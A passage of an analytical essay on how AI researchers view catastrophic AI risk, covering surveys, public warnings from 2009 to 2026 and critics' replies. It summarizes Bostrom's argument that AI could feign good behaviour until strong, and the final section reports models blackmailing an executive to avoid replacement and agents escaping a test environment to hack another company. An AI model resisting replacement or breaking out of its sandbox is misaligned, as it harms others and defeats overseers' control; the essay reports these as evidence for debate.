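A larger survey by a team at University College London, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), produced very different results. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers in an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey was open for a month in June and July 2024, and respondents were not paid. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those, 5,318 finished, and the analysis covers 4,260, or about 4.3% of the people invited.

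Of the AI researchers surveyed, 9% thought that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, while 87% thought that the benefits equalled or outweighed the risks. In a 2023 British government survey, 28% of the public thought that the risks were greater.

The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories. No single worry dominated. The table shows the seven most common, followed by two categories about losing control of AI.

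| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team divided the answers, because advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories. An answer could fall into as many as three categories, so the total for these three and the last two in the table could be from 4% to 12%. The more common worries were also split across categories. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so under any grouping, researchers were more worried about what people do with AI than about AI escaping control.

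The answers about hype are direct evidence that dramatic accounts annoy some researchers. One respondent complained both about people who overhype AI and about people who talk about it "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". The hype category covers inflated promises as well as inflated fears, so fewer than 5% named alarm as their main worry. Hype was the greatest worry for 10% of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable, but for only 2% of those who did. This fits Field's finding that people's ideas of what AI is correlate with their view of the risk.

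Annoyance also seems stronger in companies than in universities. Researchers in companies were more likely to name hype (7% compared with 4%) and to agree that the public worries too much about AI risks. If popular warnings had mainly damaged the subject's reputation among academics, one might expect the opposite. But people in companies have products to defend, and academics tired of the topic may have ignored the survey.

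### How 5% and 3% can both be right

Karanam, a member of the UCL team, presented the results to general readers as an answer to warnings from AI "doomers". The article's title raises the question of whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and gives the answer "Our survey suggests not," which doesn't follow from the 3% figure.

A researcher could put the chance that AI eventually causes extinction, or something as bad, at 5% and still worry most about AI-made disinformation, because she is nearly certain it will distort elections within a few years. If every AI researcher were like her, Grace's team, which asks for a probability of extinction, would report a median of 5%. The UCL team, which asks for the one thing that worries each researcher most, would report that nobody named existential risk.

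In Grace's 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Respondents also rated how much concern eleven possible dangers deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

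The imagined researcher may seem inconsistent, since a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which is surely worse than a distorted election. She might reply that she doesn't decide how much to worry by calculating expected deaths, or that she can do something about disinformation. Or she might admit that her 5% was a guess she had never thought about before opening the survey, which is roughly what critics of Grace's surveys suspect.

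### The dispute over wording and sponsors

Critics in Scientific American suspected Grace's 2023 survey of leaning towards alarm. Its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both support work on existential risk. The UCL team objects that the survey's questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. The team also argues that expressing the risk as a probability hides how uncertain researchers are and leaves no room for anyone who would describe the danger in other terms.

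In October 2025, Grace replied to the main criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents could receive $50, and 15% of those invited took part. Of those who started, 95% finished, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Grace also doubts that the funders influenced the results, because money for such surveys was easy to find and much of it went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias.

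She concedes that a few researchers refuse on principle. When her team asked people in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 replied. Two of them gave reasons that included opposition to the likely effects of the research, such as attention going to long-term risks instead of present problems. From this she guesses that at most about 10% of those who declined did so because of their opinions, which she says would hardly matter. The median answer would still be 5% even if all these objectors had answered zero, provided that everyone else resembles the respondents. Out of every 100 people invited, 85 didn't take part, so 8.5 would be objectors. Counting them as zeros makes the median for all 100 the answer at about the 45th percentile among respondents, which is also 5%. But the rest of those who declined may not resemble the respondents, and 12 replies are very weak evidence for the 10% figure.

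Grace's best evidence against bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They can't have joined the survey out of concern about extinction, so the result didn't come from a few people who were already very worried. But the same finding supports the critics' other complaint. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be what a numerate person writes for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

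A study by Ezra Karger and colleagues gives some reason for this suspicion. Members of the public gave probabilities of an AI catastrophe that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the chances of other rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike. Grace doubts that AI researchers would react so strongly, because they are used to numbers and because those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than other researchers. She accepts that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and that it isn't clear what kind of disaster they imagine. Some may have been thinking of permanent disempowerment rather than everyone dying, so shortening the result to a "5% risk of extinction" can be misleading.

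She defends the question only on the grounds that even rough guesses can refute the claim people used to make that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The UCL results don't undermine this defence, because 3% of the answers named existential risk as the greatest worry, and many other respondents could have been worried about it to some degree.

Grace in turn criticises the UCL survey for its low response rate, for not reporting any attempt to measure non-response bias, for not making clear how people were chosen to be invited, and for discarding a fifth of the completed surveys. The UCL team's 2026 paper answers some of these criticisms by explaining how the team chose which authors to invite and that it excluded people who hadn't agreed to a consent form. It also acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond. The low response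 rate remains the more serious weakness, because even a small tendency for one kind of researcher to respond more often would change the shares in the table.

The UCL team also has a point of view. Its members work on responsible innovation, want policymakers to deal with risks the public already cares about, and call the 3% a "corrective" to AI safety's interest in speculative dangers. Both surveys are useful when read with their questions in mind. They suggest that many AI researchers won't dismiss the possibility of a catastrophe (Grace) but that few put it first (UCL).

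### Support for slowing down

Grace's survey had a fourth wave in 2024, but in October 2025 she was still describing its results as "coming soon". The more recent evidence comes from surveys that asked different questions, about the pace of AI development.

In 2023 Grace's team asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In response, 35% chose slower progress (including 5% who chose "much slower"), 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster progress. In the UCL survey the following summer, four in ten disagreed that people should develop AI as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Together, the surveys don't show growing support for slower progress, because someone content with the current speed could also reject "as quickly as possible".

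The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, put similar questions to 475 people for a 2025 report. O'Donovan and colleagues note that 77% would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly. Still, 70% rejected the idea of halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems. About three-quarters thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and many of them would therefore have seen little urgency in a halt.

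Opinion may have moved a long way by late 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. If the respondents resembled Grace's, that would be a big change from 2023. But the figure can't establish how far opinion has moved without details of the survey's sample, exact question, response rate and sponsor. A combined figure for "slowing or stopping" is also weak evidence of support for a halt, since in 2023 nearly everyone who wanted slower progress wanted it only somewhat slower.

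Wording also matters in polls of the public. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five American polls from 2026, each with a differently worded question, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. If the November figure is sound, researchers have moved towards the public's view during a period of rising alarm, the opposite of what we would expect from a simple backlash. But by then AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The survey also appeared two months after leading AI scientists endorsed a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported. Researchers could have been responding to the incidents, the warning or the people who gave it.

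### Safety leaders and everyone else

People who lead work on existential risk and AI safety give much higher estimates of catastrophic risk than most AI researchers. In February 2026, the median among 59 of them was 25%, five times the median in Grace's 2023 survey. The gap partly reflects selection, because people who think an AI catastrophe very unlikely have little reason to spend a career preventing it. A critic of the poll also objected that the organisers had chosen participants partly because they shared the organisers' outlook, and had told them to read memos by some of the movement's central figures. The two surveys are also more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time, so machine-learning researchers' median may have risen since 2023.

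Karger and colleagues asked several kinds of expert in 2022 about a narrower risk, that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. The median estimate was 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, 3% among AI experts, and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The difference between the first two groups could be chance, because there were only 15 existential-risk specialists and their plausible range ran from about 2% to 14%. The superforecasters gave clearly lower estimates and have no obvious professional reason to resent AI safety, so their answers suggest that people can doubt the extinction claim on its merits.

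A machine-learning professor who reads the leaders in AI safety will therefore see a risk estimate several times higher than most colleagues would give. If the professor finds it alarmist, a calmer tone would not resolve the disagreement about the number. Some researchers reject even the fairly sober claim that catastrophe is plausible, rather than likely. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 64% disagreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, though only about one in twenty people in the field took part.

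### What the trends can show about framing

The surveys are evidence against the strongest version of the backlash claim, that popular warnings made catastrophic risk disreputable among AI researchers. Between 2016 and 2023, the subject spread from blogs and a few books to newspaper front pages. Over the same years, the median estimate stayed level, support for safety research rose by about 20 points, and respondents came to rate Russell's problem as more important. A moderate backlash is harder to rule out, because better AI systems may have made the danger more believable while lurid accounts made it less so, and the two effects could have roughly cancelled out.

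The population also changed between waves. For each wave, Grace's team contacts researchers who published in the previous year, and many of those contacted in 2023 were still students in 2016. Suppose that the average estimate among established researchers is 8%, and that a popular book irritates them and lowers it to 5%. The book also draws students into the field, and after a few years they make up a fifth of all authors, with an average estimate of 20%. The new overall average is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. The book would have had both of the effects claimed for dramatic accounts, recruiting newcomers and lowering the subject's standing among established researchers, but the survey would show no change.

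Detecting this would require surveying the same people every year and asking what they had read or heard about AI risk since the last survey, and whether they now thought better or worse of alignment researchers. The second question is needed because respondents could lower their estimate of the danger without thinking less of the people who study it.

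## How computer scientists answered successive waves of public alarm

After each public warning, computer scientists published replies that help explain why researchers hold the views they report in surveys, though most of the replies come from people who enjoy debate.

### The 2009 panel

In a 2005 bestseller, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted a "singularity", when machines would improve themselves faster than people could follow. Kurzweil welcomed this, while a small group around Eliezer Yudkowsky feared it. Both relied on trends in computing power and on philosophical argument, because no AI system of the time improved itself in this way.

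Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers to consider such ideas. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975. In their interim report that August, the panellists were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, but they also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

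In a mild form of boundary work, the panellists treated the technical problem as part of computer science and excluded the futurists' story. Horvitz told the New York Times that the story reminded him of the Rapture, so its religious flavour can't have helped, but the panel objected mainly because they thought the events were improbable. The idea had little credibility among AI researchers before the meeting, and the panel's report didn't change that.

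### Superintelligence and overpopulation on Mars

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine as good as people at designing AI could improve itself and soon far surpass them. He argued that intelligence would not make its goals humane, so a system built to make paperclips might pursue nothing else and would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. It might also behave well while it was weak and act against its makers once it was strong enough to succeed, so good behaviour in tests would be little evidence that it was safe. The book was long and careful but contained almost no machine learning.

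Celebrities then reduced the argument to short warnings. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and added that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that AI researchers were "summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in 2015, when he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The joke implies that the worry is premature, though the problem might become real one day. Stuart Russell later answered that a better comparison would be a project to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

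Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015 and took the argument more seriously. Davis doubted that a machine slightly cleverer than people would soon become almost all-powerful. He also thought Bostrom exaggerated how hard it would be to give a machine morals. He suggested that a designer could tell it to do only what certain admirable people, now dead, would have approved of, and could fit an off switch it could not reach. Bostrom's supporters would reply that a system may understand what those people wanted without caring about it. A popular book had started an ordinary academic dispute in a leading journal.

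The subject was also becoming respectable through calmer appeals. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three leading figures in deep learning. That same month Musk, who had talked about demons three months earlier, gave the institute ten million dollars for research. Academics were willing to take the money. Nearly 300 teams applied for a share, and 37 received grants.

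Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to show in MIT Technology Review in September 2016 that experts weren't worried. He criticised the poll by Müller and Bostrom for relying on unrepresentative groups, and asked AAAI's fellows, among the most distinguished people in the field, when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none said within ten years, 7.5% said in ten to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded that for 92.5% of them, superintelligence lay "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

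Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A person can worry about something more than 25 years away, and Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Etzioni's figures support them to some extent, because three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence eventually. But his survey counted against claims that the danger was close.

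In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than a hundred researchers and others to Asilomar, where they adopted 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90% of those present. One said that people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks from AI in proportion to their expected impact. The institute had chosen the guests, so they were not a fair sample of the field. Still, prominent AI researchers were now willing to publicly treat loss of control as a risk worth planning for, whereas Horvitz's panel had tried to reassure the public about it eight years earlier. The celebrities' alarm didn't prevent this change, but it is hard to say whether it helped, because deep learning had also made rapid progress, AlphaGo had beaten a Go champion, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had given researchers technical questions to work on.

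### GPT-2 and the suspicion of publicity

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly coherent text, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI was warning about misuse rather than extinction, but several newspapers reported that it had built an AI too dangerous to release.

Many academics were scornful. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". He regarded GPT-2 as a larger version of known methods and thought it had received far more attention than it deserved. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech complained that withholding the model kept academics from checking the claims while the press repeated them. That August, two students who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University released their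 own copy. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

This is the clearest case in which a public warning annoyed the researchers best placed to judge it. They had concrete reasons, since OpenAI had asked them to accept a danger without seeing the evidence and had gained a lot of publicity by doing so. The warning seems to have hurt OpenAI's reputation for openness, but I know of no sign that it hurt alignment research.

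The argument resumed in April 2026, when Anthropic shared its Mythos Preview model only with selected companies because the model was good at finding software vulnerabilities. LeCun was sceptical, and Gary Marcus felt that "we were played".

### The letters of 2023

The next alarm came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute responded to OpenAI's release of GPT-4 that month with an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Bengio, Russell and Musk, though most signatories were not AI experts. It listed worries that computer scientists took seriously to very different degrees, from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. That week, Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that the pause was inadequate and that everyone on Earth would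 die if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions.

The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its listed authors, who included the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, responded to the letter within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking AI-generated media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that the harm came from companies already exploiting workers and spreading biased systems, and that talk of imaginary digital minds distracted regulators from those companies. Because they objected to this focus, a calmer letter about digital minds would have drawn the same criticism.

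Nineteen current and former leaders of AAAI published their own letter, acknowledging risks but focusing more on benefits and the need for research. Ng and LeCun argued against the pause in an online discussion, saying that it would slow useful work and that nobody knew how to build the systems people feared.

In May, hundreds of professors and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* responded that summer. Many researchers and ethicists had told the journal that such talk frustrated them, and the editors agreed for two reasons. First, an image of all-powerful AI encourages countries to race for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Second, it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.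 Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning professor at New York University who had once worked under Bengio, also objected to the people raising the alarm, telling VentureBeat that he disliked the idea of a few heroic scientists who would save everyone.

The topic advanced despite this annoyance. In May 2024 *Science* published a paper on managing extreme AI risks by Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors, many of them academics. Governments held a summit on AI safety in Britain and appointed Bengio to chair an international scientific report. The best sign of a backlash is the possible fall in high risk estimates between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys.

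Attention then faded. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* observes that policymakers moved away from the subject at the 2025 summit in Paris. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* suggested that people had simply started using AI for work, school and birthday parties. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that mentioning super-AI creates a "sort of immune reaction" in politicians and the public because "it sounds like science fiction".

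### AI 2027 and its critics

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research, with each generation building the next. In one of the two endings, the company keeps racing against China and the AI kills nearly everyone; in the other, the company slows down enough to keep control. The group also published the forecasts behind the plot, which gave critics more to check than the story alone.

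Bengio recommended the scenario as a way to notice important questions, while saying that nobody has a crystal ball. Ali Farhadi, who had succeeded Etzioni at the Allen Institute, told the New York Times that the forecast did not seem grounded in scientific evidence. The vivid story also brought technical readers to the timeline model, and some of them found real faults in it. A physicist who blogs as "titotal" found that one of the model's curves would produce superhuman programmers within a few years from almost any starting point. The group accepted some of these criticisms and revised the model, and Kokotajlo later moved his own expected dates back.

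The most substantial alternative came later that month, when the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because organisations need time to change how they work and are slow to trust new tools with anything dangerous. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject both utopian and dystopian accounts for treating AI as something like "a separate species".

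The AI Futures Project's forecasters replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI would start improving itself within two to ten years, after which any list of things it can't do would be out of date. They also thanked Narayanan and Kapoor for the effort they had put into the debate. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, published a year after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, was less polite and attributed the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true.

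In November 2025 members of both camps published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that truly general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about whether it would. Two of the field's best-known sceptics were willing to work with forecasters who had published a dramatic scenario, perhaps because the forecasters had done calculations and were willing to correct them.

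### Why Yudkowsky and Soares chose to be blunt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that companies train AI systems rather than design them, so nobody can specify what the systems will want. In their view, a superintelligent system would probably want something that humans were no use for, and people would get only one chance to align it because a failure would kill them before they could learn from it. They therefore want an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

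Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say at the start of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the title is not hyperbole, and they defend their bluntness largely on the grounds that they believe the claim. Their institute had announced in 2024 that it would try to shatter the limits of acceptable opinion rather than move them gradually. Soares gave a more practical reason in *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger*, an online essay from June 2025. In his experience, listeners copy the speaker's attitude. They find talk of extinction shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, but often take it seriously if the speaker plainly states it as a serious concern. His examples came largely from conversations with officials and from the book's endorsements, which exceeded his hopes. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) quotes him as saying "We've run out of time" to put adequate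 technical safeguards in place.

Marius Hobbhahn had the opposite experience with academics, though he too found lawmakers more receptive. Soares's evidence is selective, because people who found him absurd had little reason to endorse his book.

Some technical experts did praise the book. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, called it "sober", and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who does research on AI, called it the most important book of the decade, though he runs the Future of Life Institute and already shared its concern. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote what he called "a non-review", in which he disagreed that there would be only one chance to get AI right. He expected capabilities to grow more continuously, so that developers could learn from the failures of weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. Kraus (2025),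 in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal site Lawfare, recalled that Yudkowsky had already announced a strategy of "death with dignity" on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke. Even so, the review's title treats the questions as open, not silly.

That October, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gave five academics' answers. Three said no, according to Startup Daily's *We asked 5 experts if AI is an existential risk* (2025). The split suggests that the question was by then a normal one to ask academics, though five people can't represent a field. Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed a statement that month calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed it could be safe. Two years earlier, the comparable request had been for a six-month pause.

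### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out his argument. Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the commercial pressure on them, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

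Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

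None of them offered much technical backing in these posts. Coxon later conceded that he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity, and found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Hobbhahn thought the lack of such explanations made academics suspicious.

Established researchers supported the warning anyway. Chivers reported that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, said recent progress had made him see a meaningful risk of losing control in the very near term. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Christiano predicts that people will permanently lose control if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Scribner reports in *Here's how AI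 could kill us all* (2026) that a month earlier Hinton had given a range of 10% to 20% himself, but had told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

Coxon's warning reached far more people than earlier ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with posts about two similar resignations. Jan Leike's posts on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, although he was less senior than Leike and said much the same thing. Lichtenberg suspects that the public was more willing to listen because it had turned against data centres that spring. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true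 warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence of whether Coxon was right, and only weak evidence of what computer scientists thought of him.

### Dissent within the field

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was among the angriest critics. His essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* calls the rhetoric "brazen, anti-humanist, and, quite frankly, deranged". He then tries to state the danger more precisely. An AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out. Newport thinks agents become hazardous when developers give them hacking tools, remove the model's guardrails, put few limits on their actions and leave them running unsupervised for days, a combination he compares to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog.

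Newport doesn't believe such agents can become superintelligent, and says many computer scientists without ties to Silicon Valley agree. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but still wants companies to stop developing this type of agent immediately. Although he rejects the extinction claim and the way the Anthropic researchers made it, his remedy would constrain Anthropic more than most academic proposals would.

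Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher formerly at the Allen Institute, was gentler in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thought Coxon was sincere and criticised people who had attacked him personally. Lambert considered the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but thought AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and biological risks were well worth debating. His technical disagreement was about self-improvement. AI systems are superhuman at some tasks, such as mathematics, but weak at others that research also needs, including intuition and creativity. People also still have to make decisions and allocate computing power, so Lambert expects AI's contribution to AI research to bring steady gains rather than an explosion.

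Lambert also described the backlash that much of this debate is about. He feared that enthusiasts for faster AI would now dismiss every safety concern as the delusion of "doomers", leaving "a very narrow path" for people who worry about AI but not about extinction. This is one well-placed observer's forecast. If he is right, the backlash will mostly harm moderate researchers, as the theory of a harmful radical flank predicts.

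Others objected to particular scenarios. IT之家's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, cites Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and president of an AI university in Abu Dhabi. Xing said that a computer-generated blueprint for a virus is completely different from a virus, which needs materials, manufacturing and workable biology. He thought anyone who equated the two was either lying for attention or ignorant. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, complained that people confuse AI as a tool in human hands with artificial scientists that set their own goals. Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Marcus, too, knew of no realistic extinction scenario.

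Belshaw (2026), in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, reports similar doubts from Claus Wilke, who designs viruses on computers. Wilke argues that physics and biology limit what any designer can do, so a virus is unlikely to be both extremely lethal and extremely contagious. This is a strong objection to one route to catastrophe, however calmly someone describes it, but other routes to extinction would need separate rebuttals.

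### The charge that doom is an advertisement

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks. Such critics accept a company's claim that its product will change everything, but say the change will be terrible. Vinsel was writing about technology in general, but others soon applied the idea to AI risk. On this view, someone who warns that a chatbot's successor may conquer the world is helping the company sell the chatbot.

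The timing of Hubinger's estimate helped the critics' case. He posted it in September 2026, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a value of perhaps two trillion dollars. According to Axios, critics said that Anthropic and OpenAI were raising their valuations and inviting regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told ABC News that the arguments were "sci-fi", appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking" and helped the laboratories to recruit. If he is right, some of the people attracted by dramatic accounts go to work on building the technology.

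Ball makes the most thoughtful version of this case in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect*. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and presenting its staff as geniuses whose inventions are beyond everyone else. Journalists then assume that the people who build AI know best whether it will kill us. Bender made a related complaint about how news outlets decided who counted as an expert. Building language models doesn't make anyone an authority on epidemics, war or how institutions respond to danger, so the complaint has force even if the builders are sincere.

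Coxon anticipated the accusation of marketing, writing that this was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios in a *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He also said that executives softened their fears in public to sound sensible. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and Bengio and Russell are academics with no chatbot to sell. It would also be strange for a manufacturer to advertise a product by saying it had a one in ten chance of killing the customer. Axios compares such a statement to Boeing's head of safety saying the same about the next generation of aircraft.

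These replies refute the idea that the warnings are only marketing, but the conflict of interest remains, since a company can profit from a fear that its staff sincerely hold. Lambert offers a third possibility, that people at the laboratories have lost touch with outsiders and work with "a religious energy". He also concedes that the same people predicted AI's progress better than he did, though that doesn't guarantee their next forecast will be right. None of these points about motive can show whether the danger is real.

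The complaint that talk of doom draws attention away from present harms is also hard to settle. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign of this effect among ordinary readers, but the editors of Nature were concerned about who gets invited to advise governments, which no experiment with headlines can measure. Much of this criticism has nothing to do with tone. A critic who believes that talk of superintelligence serves the companies will see a dry technical report on the subject as no better than a lurid book, and possibly worse, because officials will believe the report.

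### What changed researchers' minds

Geoffrey Hinton's history is informative because he encountered the argument for catastrophic AI risk early. In 2015 he told The New Yorker, for a profile of Bostrom, that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. Asked why he continued his research if he thought people would misuse it, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Bostrom's book didn't change his work. He left Google in 2023, after concluding from the new language models that human-level AI might be much closer than he had thought.

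Bengio has given a similar account. He signed the calm letter of 2015 but took loss of control seriously only after ChatGPT, when he shortened his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to perhaps a few years. He wrote that he had known of the arguments earlier but had avoided thinking about them because he wanted to feel good about his work. His account suggests that talking to ChatGPT overcame a resistance that a book, whether frightening or sober, was unlikely to overcome.

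Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He heard the same warnings and saw the same systems as they did, but he still considers doom from AI far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. He also doubts that language models lead to human-level intelligence. Technical beliefs explain the disagreement among the three better than how any warning was framed, though three people can't establish what persuades thousands of other researchers.

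The evidence about misbehaviour has also changed. In 2014 a machine that resisted its operators existed only in thought experiments. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, placed in a fictional office and told they were about to be replaced, often blackmailed the executive responsible. Critics could fairly say that the researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the misbehaviour had developed over months, and the company didn't learn of some of the hacks for weeks. That month, more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a petition asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development.

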